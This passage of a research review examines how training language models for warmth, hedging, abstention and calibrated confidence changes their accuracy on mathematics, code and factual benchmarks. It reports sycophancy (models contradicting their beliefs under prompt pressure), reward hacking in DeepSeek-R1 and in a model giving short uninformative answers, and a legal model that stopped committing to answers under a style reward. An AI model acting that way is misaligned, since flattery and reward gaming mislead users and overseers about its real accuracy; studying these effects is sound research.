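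Choosing the tone by subject did not help on every test, and it reduced Llama's HumanEval score by 11 points. Its clearest advantage was on MASK, which tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure from a prompt, such as a request for an article that "proves" the moon landing was a hoax. Models with a subject-dependent tone scored higher than uniformly warm ones in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. This is evidence from Shi and colleagues' data that applying warmth everywhere can do harm. However, tone may not explain the whole difference, because training on firm replies to mistaken users may also teach a model to disagree.

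EMOFACT tests the effect of users' emotions by adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions from ten of the tests. The largest loss was in the original Llama, which had received no warmth training. Its accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and to 17% when the emotional sentence came last, partly because it sometimes recommended crisis services instead of answering. The warm version, trained on the smaller dataset, fell only from 53% to 49%. On MASK, emotional sentences made the models more honest in every case.

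The EMOFACT results therefore do not reproduce Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that sadness widened the gap between warm and original models. But Shi and colleagues used EMOFACT only on models trained on the smaller dataset, which had lost little accuracy to begin with. The warm ShareGPT models would have been a closer comparison.

### Warmth from prompts

Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and the original Llama-3.1-8B. Ibrahim and colleagues also used the "global warmth" prompt below. The "selective" prompt is an instruction to be warm only on emotional subjects.

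| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini: HumanEval | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 91.5% | 68.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Light empathy | 89.6% | 67.1% | 43.6% | 43.9% |
| Moderate empathy | 87.8% | 83.7% | 39.4% | 39.6% |
| Extreme empathy | 86.1% | 83.9% | 39.0% | 33.7% |
| Global warmth | 84.6% | 83.9% | 64.6% | 21.7% |
| Selective | 90.4% | 80.9% | 35.6% | 46.0% |
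| Accuracy first | 88.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% |

GPT-4o-mini became steadily worse at mathematics as the prompts became warmer, and training data cannot explain this decline. Its programming score rose by 15 points, but warmth probably wasn't the cause, since the prompt that put accuracy first produced the same score. The programming scores fall into two groups, 67–69% and 81–84%. This gap looks more like a change in how the model presented its code than a gradual change in skill.

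Llama showed almost the reverse pattern. The global warmth prompt raised its mathematics score by 26 points and halved its medical reasoning score. The mathematics score may have risen because the longer instructions led the model to write out more working. A developer could not predict a warm prompt's effect on one model from its effect on another.

### Rewarding empathy directly

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct once by reinforcement learning, with a reward for empathy. This is closer to the training behind commercial chat models, including the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew over sycophancy. The model responded to 3,000 emotional messages, and another language model, GLM-4-9B-chat, scored its responses. The reward had roughly this form:

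$$R = \frac{3}{1/e_1 + 1/e_2 + 1/e_3} + 0.5\,q - 0.001\,\max(0,\ \ell - 768)$$

The three *e* scores measure how well the model understood the user's feelings, how warmly it expressed itself and whether it met the user's needs. Their harmonic mean is low if any of them is low. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it is 0.54, while the ordinary average is 0.7. The *q* term is the judge's rating of general quality, including accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers to check against. The last term penalises responses longer than 768 tokens.

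The empathy score on a counselling test rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Scores fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 26% to 20% on MASK. GSM8K stayed at 87% and TruthfulQA at 77%, while HumanEval rose from 45% to 49%. As in the Oxford study, factual recall got worse but mathematics did not.

The evidence is thin, however. The fall on MASK amounts to seven or eight of 125 prompts, and exact matching on TriviaQA may have penalised wordier answers. Shi and colleagues ran the training only once. They also had no comparison model trained on the same messages without the empathy reward, so the experiment cannot show whether the losses came from that reward or from reinforcement learning on emotional messages in general.

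### Other changes of character

Several studies of other personas also find that accuracy losses can have causes other than warmth. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to adopt different characters. They used DPO with in-character answers as the preferred ones, then fine-tuned each model on its own descriptions of its character and its conversations with itself. A "loving" character changed MMLU scores by about two points at most. It lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's TruthfulQA score from 54.7% to 47.4%, but a "flourishing" character, designed to tell people hard truths, lowered it almost as far, to 47.9%. The loving character raised Gemma 3 4B's score on the same test. The benchmarks scored the probabilities that models assigned to fixed answers, so they could not detect errors that appear only in conversation, and they included no mathematics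 or programming test.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, changed models' personalities without training, by adjusting the activity of selected neurons. They tested high and low versions of five personality traits, including agreeableness. Averaged over four models, each of the ten versions improved instruction-following, by 10.9 to 15.1 points, and reduced accuracy on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Since both high and low agreeableness harmed reasoning, adjusting the neurons probably did much of the damage regardless of the trait. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effects on reasoning were largest at 7 billion parameters and almost disappeared at 14 billion, which is another reason to be cautious about applying results from 8-billion-parameter models to larger ones.

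*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) found that preference training with DPO made a Gemma model calmer without lowering its scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding. Supervised fine-tuning on calm answers did not reduce the negative emotions in the model's replies. Calmness is different from warmth, but the contrast shows that results from supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to preference training.

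### Warmth and compliance inside the model

If a model represents warmth and agreement in similar ways internally, training for one could increase the other. Researchers estimate a direction for a trait by averaging the model's internal activations separately on examples with and without the trait, then subtracting one average from the other. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, −1 if they point opposite ways, and 0 if they are perpendicular.

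Cheung and Yang measured the angle between warmth and compliance with harmful requests in four models. They compared the original models with versions trained on ordinary warm rewrites and versions trained on their own data, which paired warm replies with sceptical users. The table gives the average absolute cosine of the angle.

| Model | Original | Ordinary warm training | Warm training with sceptical users |
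|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.846 | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.074 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.017 |

Their data gave a lower cosine than ordinary warm training in three of the four models, but the differences are tiny. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012. Ordinary warm training also reduced the cosine in every model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it harms models by making their representations of warmth and compliance more similar. Cheung and Yang call this evidence exploratory. It also concerns harmful requests, and a model could represent agreement with a false claim differently.

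Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, studied warmth and sycophancy by changing activations directly. Adding an amount α of a direction *u* to an activation *x* also moves it along any related direction *v*:

$$\langle v,\ x+\alpha u\rangle = \langle v, x\rangle + \alpha\,\langle v,u\rangle$$

The two directions were correlated in Llama 2 7B Chat, so the researchers also tried a transformation that gives each trait its own coordinate, so that changing one coordinate doesn't change the other.

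| Change to the model | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with the directions separated | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but sycophancy was already near its ceiling and warmth rose by only 4.5 points. Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the warmth. Separating the warmth and sycophancy directions recovered 12 or 13 points of warmth at the same level of sycophancy, but the model remained much less warm than before.

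Prompts have a similar side effect in current commercial and open models. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations that called for either resisting a user's view or acknowledging a user's feelings. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that told them to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but in seven it also led to significantly more failures to acknowledge feelings. In a smaller test with four models, an accuracy prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased these failures in two.

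## Training experiments on hedging and abstention

Hedging differs from length and warmth because a hedge is itself a claim. "I'm 90% sure that the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" contains one claim about Vanuatu and another about how likely the answer is to be right. The second can be wrong even when the first is correct. Training that rewards doubt or certainty for its own sake can therefore make answers misleading without changing the facts in them. It can also change benchmark scores without changing what the model knows, because most benchmarks mark "I don't know" as wrong.

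### Calibration and the value of a guess

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts *N* answers into bins *B<sub>m</sub>* by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|$$

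A model that states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right has an ECE of 0.30. If it had stated 60% each time, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

Most benchmarks ignore confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular ones and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess with a 25% chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average and an abstention earns nothing. Guessing pays however unsure the model is. If each error costs *L* points, a guess that is right with probability *p* beats abstaining only when

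$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 makes abstaining the better choice below 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%.

Suppose a model is given 100 questions, with a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 and a 25% chance on each of the other 40.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
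|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | 28 |
| Abstain when unsure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54 | 48 |

If training moved the model from the first policy to the second, an ordinary benchmark would show an alignment tax of 10 points, even though the model had lost no knowledge. Researchers can check for this by telling the model to make its best guess on every question.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

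They argue that models keep guessing because developers select them by such scores. Training experiments confirm that the incentive works as described. In *KARL* (2026), rewarding only correct answers drove abstention to zero early in training, while accuracy rose. *TruthRL* (2025) reports the same loss of abstention and explains part of it. The training method samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, and all of them score −1, the model gets no signal to prefer abstaining. Scoring abstentions 0 and errors −1 preserved some abstention.

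That fix, however, may teach the model to abstain on questions it could have learned to answer. *KARL* found that what the model learns about abstaining comes mostly from groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions, where abstaining always scores best. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), whose experiments included competition mathematics, found that the size of the abstention reward controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers.

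*Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centric models, measures models' knowledge separately from how they respond when they lack it. Most of the open models it uses for comparison, and two of the three frontier models, guessed on almost every question they could not answer correctly.

### A legal model that stopped giving answers

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a model for sounding like a lawyer. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with the reward

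$$R = 1.0\,\tilde c + 0.7\,\tilde l + 0.3\,\tilde w$$

where *c* counts citations, *l* counts legal jargon and *w* counts words. The tilde means that each count is expressed in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped at 3 in either direction. The reward has no term for correctness, and none for hedging either. Training and testing used 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, on subjects such as hearsay and jurisdiction, and the prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

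Accuracy fell within the first tenth of training.

| Training step | Reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The fall from 0.500 to 0.333 is a difference of only 14 questions, but accuracy kept falling. After all 476 steps, it had dropped from 50.0% to 7.2% on a larger set of 320 questions. Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine of them.

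Over the same period, the share of responses containing a gradable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Overall accuracy is this share multiplied by the accuracy of the answers given:

$$0.900\times 0.556 = 0.500 \;\text{ (before)}, \qquad 0.109\times 0.657 = 0.072 \;\text{ (after)}$$

The missing answers therefore account for the entire loss. This does not prove that training left the model's legal reasoning intact, because the 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers. On the smaller test set, the trained model gave five answers and got one right. The original model also had little legal skill for training to damage, since it was right only 55.6% of the time when it answered, and random guessing would score 50%.

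Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and prove that never committing to an answer is an optimal policy under a reward that gives no credit for answering. A simpler explanation is that the token limit cut off the model's answers. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising up to about 308 words, which would not fit within that limit. By the end of training, responses averaged exactly 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last. Running the trained model with a higher limit would show which explanation is right, but the researchers left that for future work.

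Either way, rewarding a style made the model much less useful. However, the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kinds of legal question, so they measured the damage only within that domain. They ran the training once and did not test mathematics or code.

### Overconfidence

Preference training can also push a model towards too much certainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* compared two public models, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other by DPO, with their versions from before preference training. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions, the earlier versions gave varied ratings, while the later ones gave mostly high ones. A likely cause is that reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

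The effect of reinforcement learning on calibration is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper reports that calibration generally got worse, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell for Llama-3-8B in nine of 12 comparisons. The table shows three of these, in which the model wrote out its reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Approximate average confidence before and after |
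|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.8%, 73.9% | 0.437, 0.257 | 98.5%, 99.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 71.0%, 73.6% | 0.193, 0.177 | 90.3%, 91.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7%, 41.1% | 0.444, 0.473 | 86.1%, 88.4% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin. By this estimate, confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by at most about two points. ECE usually fell because accuracy rose more. Preference training slightly raised the confidence of a model that was already far too confident, and the model's GSM8K score rose by 19 points.

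Training can make a model overconfident even when the reward doesn't depend on human preferences. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers alone. Its average confidence on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The reward is the same for a lucky guess and a well-founded answer, so the model gains nothing by expressing doubt.

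### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 after each answer, and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward for correctness:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2, \qquad c = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*², which peaks at *p*² when *q* = *p*. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. When it does so, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.64 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

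The reward needs both parts because, with the calibration term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. If the full reward used a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, that wrong answer would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average.

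Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, which asks factual questions about supplied paragraphs, and separately on mathematics.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy, same domain | ECE, same domain | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
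| Mathematics, correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, correctness and calibration | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| The same, after an SFT warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

The calibration reward lowered accuracy in the training domain by less than one point. For the models trained on HotpotQA, average accuracy rose across the other domains, which included GSM8K and MATH500, but the average covers six tests, so accuracy in mathematics could still have fallen. The one large drop came after a warm-up in which the model imitated discussions of uncertainty that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 500 problems. In other domains, that model scored below the untrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made it forget what it had learned earlier. As in the warmth experiments, imitating example text seems to have done more harm than the style it was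 meant to teach.

Ma and colleagues tested the same reward on Qwen3-8B and found larger losses, including in code. They also tried separating the two rewards, so that correctness affects only the reasoning and the answer, and calibration affects only the stated confidence.

| Test | Correctness | Correctness and calibration | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
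| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% | 41.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 28.3% | 24.1% | 28.3% |
| Average of five mathematics tests | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 32.0% | 26.7% | 31.4% |
| HumanEval Plus | 94.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% |

In mathematics, the combined reward lowered the average score by less than a point, because gains on easier tests nearly offset the AIME losses. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the 2024 drop is about two problems. The coding losses are more consistent, since scores fell on all three tests.

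Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to a gradient conflict. Training can make an overconfident model less confident by making its confident answers less probable, but those answers are also the ones most often right. However, their proof treats accuracy as fixed when calculating the calibration gradient, although raising accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. With a squared-error penalty, including this effect removes the conflict. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof, since the measured losses disappear when the rewards are separate.

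*RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same formula and aims to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy". *CalibraRL* (2026) combines a similar penalty with abstention and reports better calibration on three question-answering benchmarks.

Calibration learned in one domain can carry over to another. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained only on mathematics whose calibration on SimpleQA rivalled that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered very few of the questions correctly. A model that learns to express too much doubt in chat might likewise do so in mathematics.

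### Hedging in chat and its effect on mathematics and code

No known study shows that rewarding hedging in chat makes a model worse at coding or mathematics. A direct test would reward hedging whether or not the answers were right, then test the model on mathematics and code after telling it to answer every question. The two closest experiments rewarded doubt only when it was appropriate, or when it prevented an error, and neither found clear harm.

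*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* retrained a reward model to prefer high stated confidence after good answers and low confidence after bad ones, then used it for reinforcement learning on a general collection of prompts. Llama-3-8B trained this way scored 77.0% on GSM8K, compared with 74.3% when trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model. Mistral-7B scored 59.8%, compared with 60.4% with the ordinary reward model.

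The other experiment used real chat prompts. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded a response with 1 if a checker found nothing in it that contradicted retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" therefore earned a 1. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When told to guess, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the facts.

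For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same prompts but used a language model's rating of overall quality, from 0 to 10, as the reward. Minerva is a mathematics test, and MBPP is a programming test.

| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | Reward for no errors | Reward for judged quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.8% | 93.4% | 88.1% |
| Minerva | 80.7% | 82.3% | 77.7% |
| HumanEval | 83.5% | 86.1% | 83.8% |
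| MBPP | 67.4% | 67.6% | 66.3% |

The reward that allowed abstention did not lower any of these scores, and a 4-billion-parameter model lost less than one point on GSM8K and on each coding test. But large losses were unlikely because Chen and colleagues used a KL penalty and stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model exploited the reward by giving short, uninformative answers.

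The reward for judged quality lowered GSM8K mathematics scores by 4.7 points for the larger model and 4.1 for the smaller one. In an example from the paper, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, because the judge gave more weight to detail than to accuracy. The judge rated overall quality, so style may be only part of the cause. But training used the same chat prompts for both rewards, so a mismatch between those prompts and the mathematics tests cannot by itself explain why only one reward lowered the scores.

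## Benchmark scores before and after preference training

Developers rarely reward style alone, because annotators and reward models usually judge style and substance together. Since 2022, developers and research groups have published benchmark scores from before and after training on these mixed rewards. Some models lost a few points in mathematics or code, while others gained more than twenty. These scores can show whether a training stage did harm overall, but not how much of the change came from style.

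### The first measurements

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used SFT and RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In 85% of comparisons, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

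Ouyang and colleagues found that their model's scores on several older tests fell below GPT-3's during reinforcement learning. These were SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a text, and a French-to-English translation test. The researchers called this decline an alignment tax, and greatly reduced it by mixing pretraining text into the updates. They measured the tax against GPT-3, so it includes any harm from the supervised fine-tuning that came before reinforcement learning.

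In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT conversations and used the result as their "before" model, so their comparison excludes any harm from that fine-tuning. They then had the model write several answers to each prompt, fine-tuned it on the highest-reward answers and repeated the process. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose and then fell, much as the theory of over-optimisation predicts. Because reward and training time increased together, the losses may have come from the extra updates rather than from anything the reward favoured.

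A change of style alone could lower some of these scores. SQuAD and DROP compare the words of an answer with those of a short reference answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer. If the reference is "Port Vila", the answer "Port Vila" scores 1. "The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila" scores 0.5, because the usual scoring program drops "the" and only two of the remaining six words match. A model that learns to reply in full sentences could therefore lose half its score without making a mistake. The common-sense tests are multiple-choice and less affected by this problem, so the late drop in their scores is better evidence of real damage.

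*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) reports results by subject for a Chinese chat model with 32 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored the model's answers from 1 to 10 before preference training (the SFT model) and after either DPO or reinforcement learning.

| Subject | Before | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5.87 | 6.12 | 5.85 |
| Logic | 5.42 | 5.60 | 6.02 |
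| Professional knowledge | 7.47 | 7.27 | 7.27 |
| Writing | 7.45 | 7.97 | 7.92 |
| Open questions | 7.13 | 8.34 | 8.18 |
| Role play | 7.38 | 8.17 | 7.96 |

Scores rose most on open questions and role play, and barely changed in mathematics. Hou and colleagues suggest that human preferences depend more on style and formatting than on deep reasoning. Average answer length grew from 306 tokens to 411 with DPO and 380 with reinforcement learning, which may have led GPT-4 to give higher scores. But human judges' preferences followed a similar pattern. In creative writing they preferred the reinforcement-learning model in 40% of comparisons and the SFT model in 8%, while in mathematics the figures were 16% and 14%.

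Reinforcement learning also caused some failures that don't show up in these averages. The model sometimes produced invalid JSON, and it began to call itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM. A program that depends on valid JSON would stop working even if the model's knowledge and reasoning were unchanged.

### Losses in reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* reports the clearest published case of a preference reward rising while a programming score fell. DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. The company kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length, and had the reward model score only the final summary to interfere less with the reasoning. Even so, the reward rose during reinforcement learning while performance on programming contest problems from Codeforces fell.

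DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and attributes it to biases or errors in the reward model, without saying which ones. Length bias is less likely because the pairs were matched for length, but the reward model could still have favored certain formatting or tone. It also may not have learned to score answers that need extended reasoning accurately, since its training data contained only questions that don't. The published evidence is a curve, with no comparison run that used the same prompts and a different reward.

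DeepSeek responded by applying the preference reward only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. Training also used verifiable rewards for mathematics, code and logic throughout that stage.

| Test | Before the last stage | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
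| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The last stage as a whole caused no loss in mathematics or programming, although a Chinese version of SimpleQA fell from 66.9% to 63.7%. The verifiable rewards may have offset some damage from the preference reward. DeepSeek's table has no scores from just before the final 400 steps, which would help show whether this happened.

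The same table shows a much larger drop between two models trained separately from the same base model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. The next model in the table, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, scored 59.0%. This drop is not an alignment tax, because the two scores don't come from before and after the same training.

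Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a better sequence of scores in *Qwen3 Technical Report* because they followed one 32-billion-parameter model through three training stages. They first trained it to reason, then fine-tuned it so that users could switch the reasoning off, and finally applied reinforcement learning on general tasks. The scores below are with reasoning switched on.

| Test | After reasoning training | After fine-tuning | After general reinforcement learning |
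|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA (noticing false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The chat and instruction scores rose a lot, while the hardest mathematics and programming scores fell slightly. The AIME score fell by 2.4 points, equivalent to less than one of the exam's 30 problems, and most of that loss came from fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The programming score lost 1.2 points from fine-tuning and 1.5 from general reinforcement learning.

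With reasoning switched off, general reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from 28.5 to 31.0 and left LiveCodeBench almost unchanged. The training may therefore have made the model's long reasoning slightly less effective rather than erased mathematical knowledge, which should have lowered the score with reasoning on and off. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and says it accepted this loss to make the model more versatile. That explanation concerns the training tasks rather than style.

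### A sweep of DPO settings

A developer who trains with DPO has to choose β, which sets how the loss weighs changes from the reference model. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, trained three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1. Each run started from a fresh copy and lasted 200 steps. Pollanen then tested the models with 14 short probes, three of them in logic, by comparing the probabilities of a correct answer *y*<sup>+</sup> and a wrong one *y*<sup>−</sup>:

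$$m = \frac{\log\pi(y^+\mid x)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log\pi(y^-\mid x)}{|y^-|}$$

Dividing by length keeps longer answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. A positive *m* means the model favours the correct answer.

Developers often choose a DPO model by its preference margin, which measures how strongly the model has learned to favour the preferred answers in the training data. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between preference margin and average score on the logic probes was −0.91 across the 13 settings, so choosing the model with the highest margin would tend to select one that did worse on logic.

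This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures how regularly two quantities move together, not how far, and Pollanen describes LLaMA's logic results as flat. The average stayed negative at the other learning rates Pollanen tried, so the model favoured wrong answers at all of them. The correlation in Mistral-7B was +0.27.

Pollanen also reports that Mistral's GSM8K score peaked at β = 0.02 while its logic probes declined. The logic average did fall, from +0.15 at β = 0.012 to −0.02 at β = 0.02. But Pollanen calls the average at the peak "strongly negative", when it was only −0.02 and was lower at nine of the other 12 settings. The average also covers just three questions, so a single question can dominate it. At β = 0.01, the individual results were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62.

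In another test, Mistral trained at β = 0.02 and then at 0.01 did worse on logic than Mistral trained only at 0.01. Pollanen concludes that the higher setting did lasting harm. But the first model had trained for 400 steps and the second for 200, so the extra training could explain the lower score. The sweep gives a good reason not to select a model by its preference margin alone. The published tables include no scores from before preference training, so the sweep doesn't measure an alignment tax.

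### Chat training that improved mathematics and code

Yin and colleagues found that preference training raised benchmark scores. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 5,000 chat prompts, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model and no reference answers. For comparison, they trained copies on 5,000 competition mathematics problems, with rewards based on either verified answers or the same reward model's scores. They trained two more copies to imitate examples, one using 5,000 chat conversations and the other using 5,000 worked mathematics solutions.

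| Training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, verified answers | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 |
| Imitating chat | 46.2 | 2.2 | 64.6 | 51.9 | 2.6 |
| Imitating mathematics | 65.8 | 14.8 | 62.2 | 49.6 | 5.2 |

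All figures are percentages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, after adjusting for length.

Preference training on chat raised the model's MATH500 score by 7.6 points and its HumanEval score by 23.8. It nearly matched training on verified mathematics, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. It did less well on AIME and MBPP, but still beat the base model on both. The reward favoured style as well as substance, and style may have helped raise the chat score. Yin and colleagues found that the model kept most of its lead on Arena-Hard after they adjusted for length and Markdown formatting.

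Training the model to imitate chat conversations, by contrast, cut its MATH500 score by 25.4 points. Even imitating mathematics solutions lowered the score by 5.8 points, so the mismatch between chat and mathematics can't be the only cause. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, may disturb its existing skills less than copying someone else's wording and steps. The comparison isn't exact, because the imitated conversations and the chat prompts came from different datasets, but it agrees with the earlier finding that supervised fine-tuning often did more damage than the style it was meant to teach.

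Part of the improvement is better presentation. Base models often ramble, and this one hit the 4,096-token limit in 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses, compared with 1.4% after chat training. The HumanEval score was 20.1% after one pass through the chat prompts and 82.3% after five. Yin and colleagues attribute the low early scores to models still learning the response format. In the 8-billion-parameter base model, correcting how line breaks and tabs appeared in the code raised the MBPP score from 9.8% to 43.1% without any training. The researchers applied that correction to every model, but other presentation problems may have remained.

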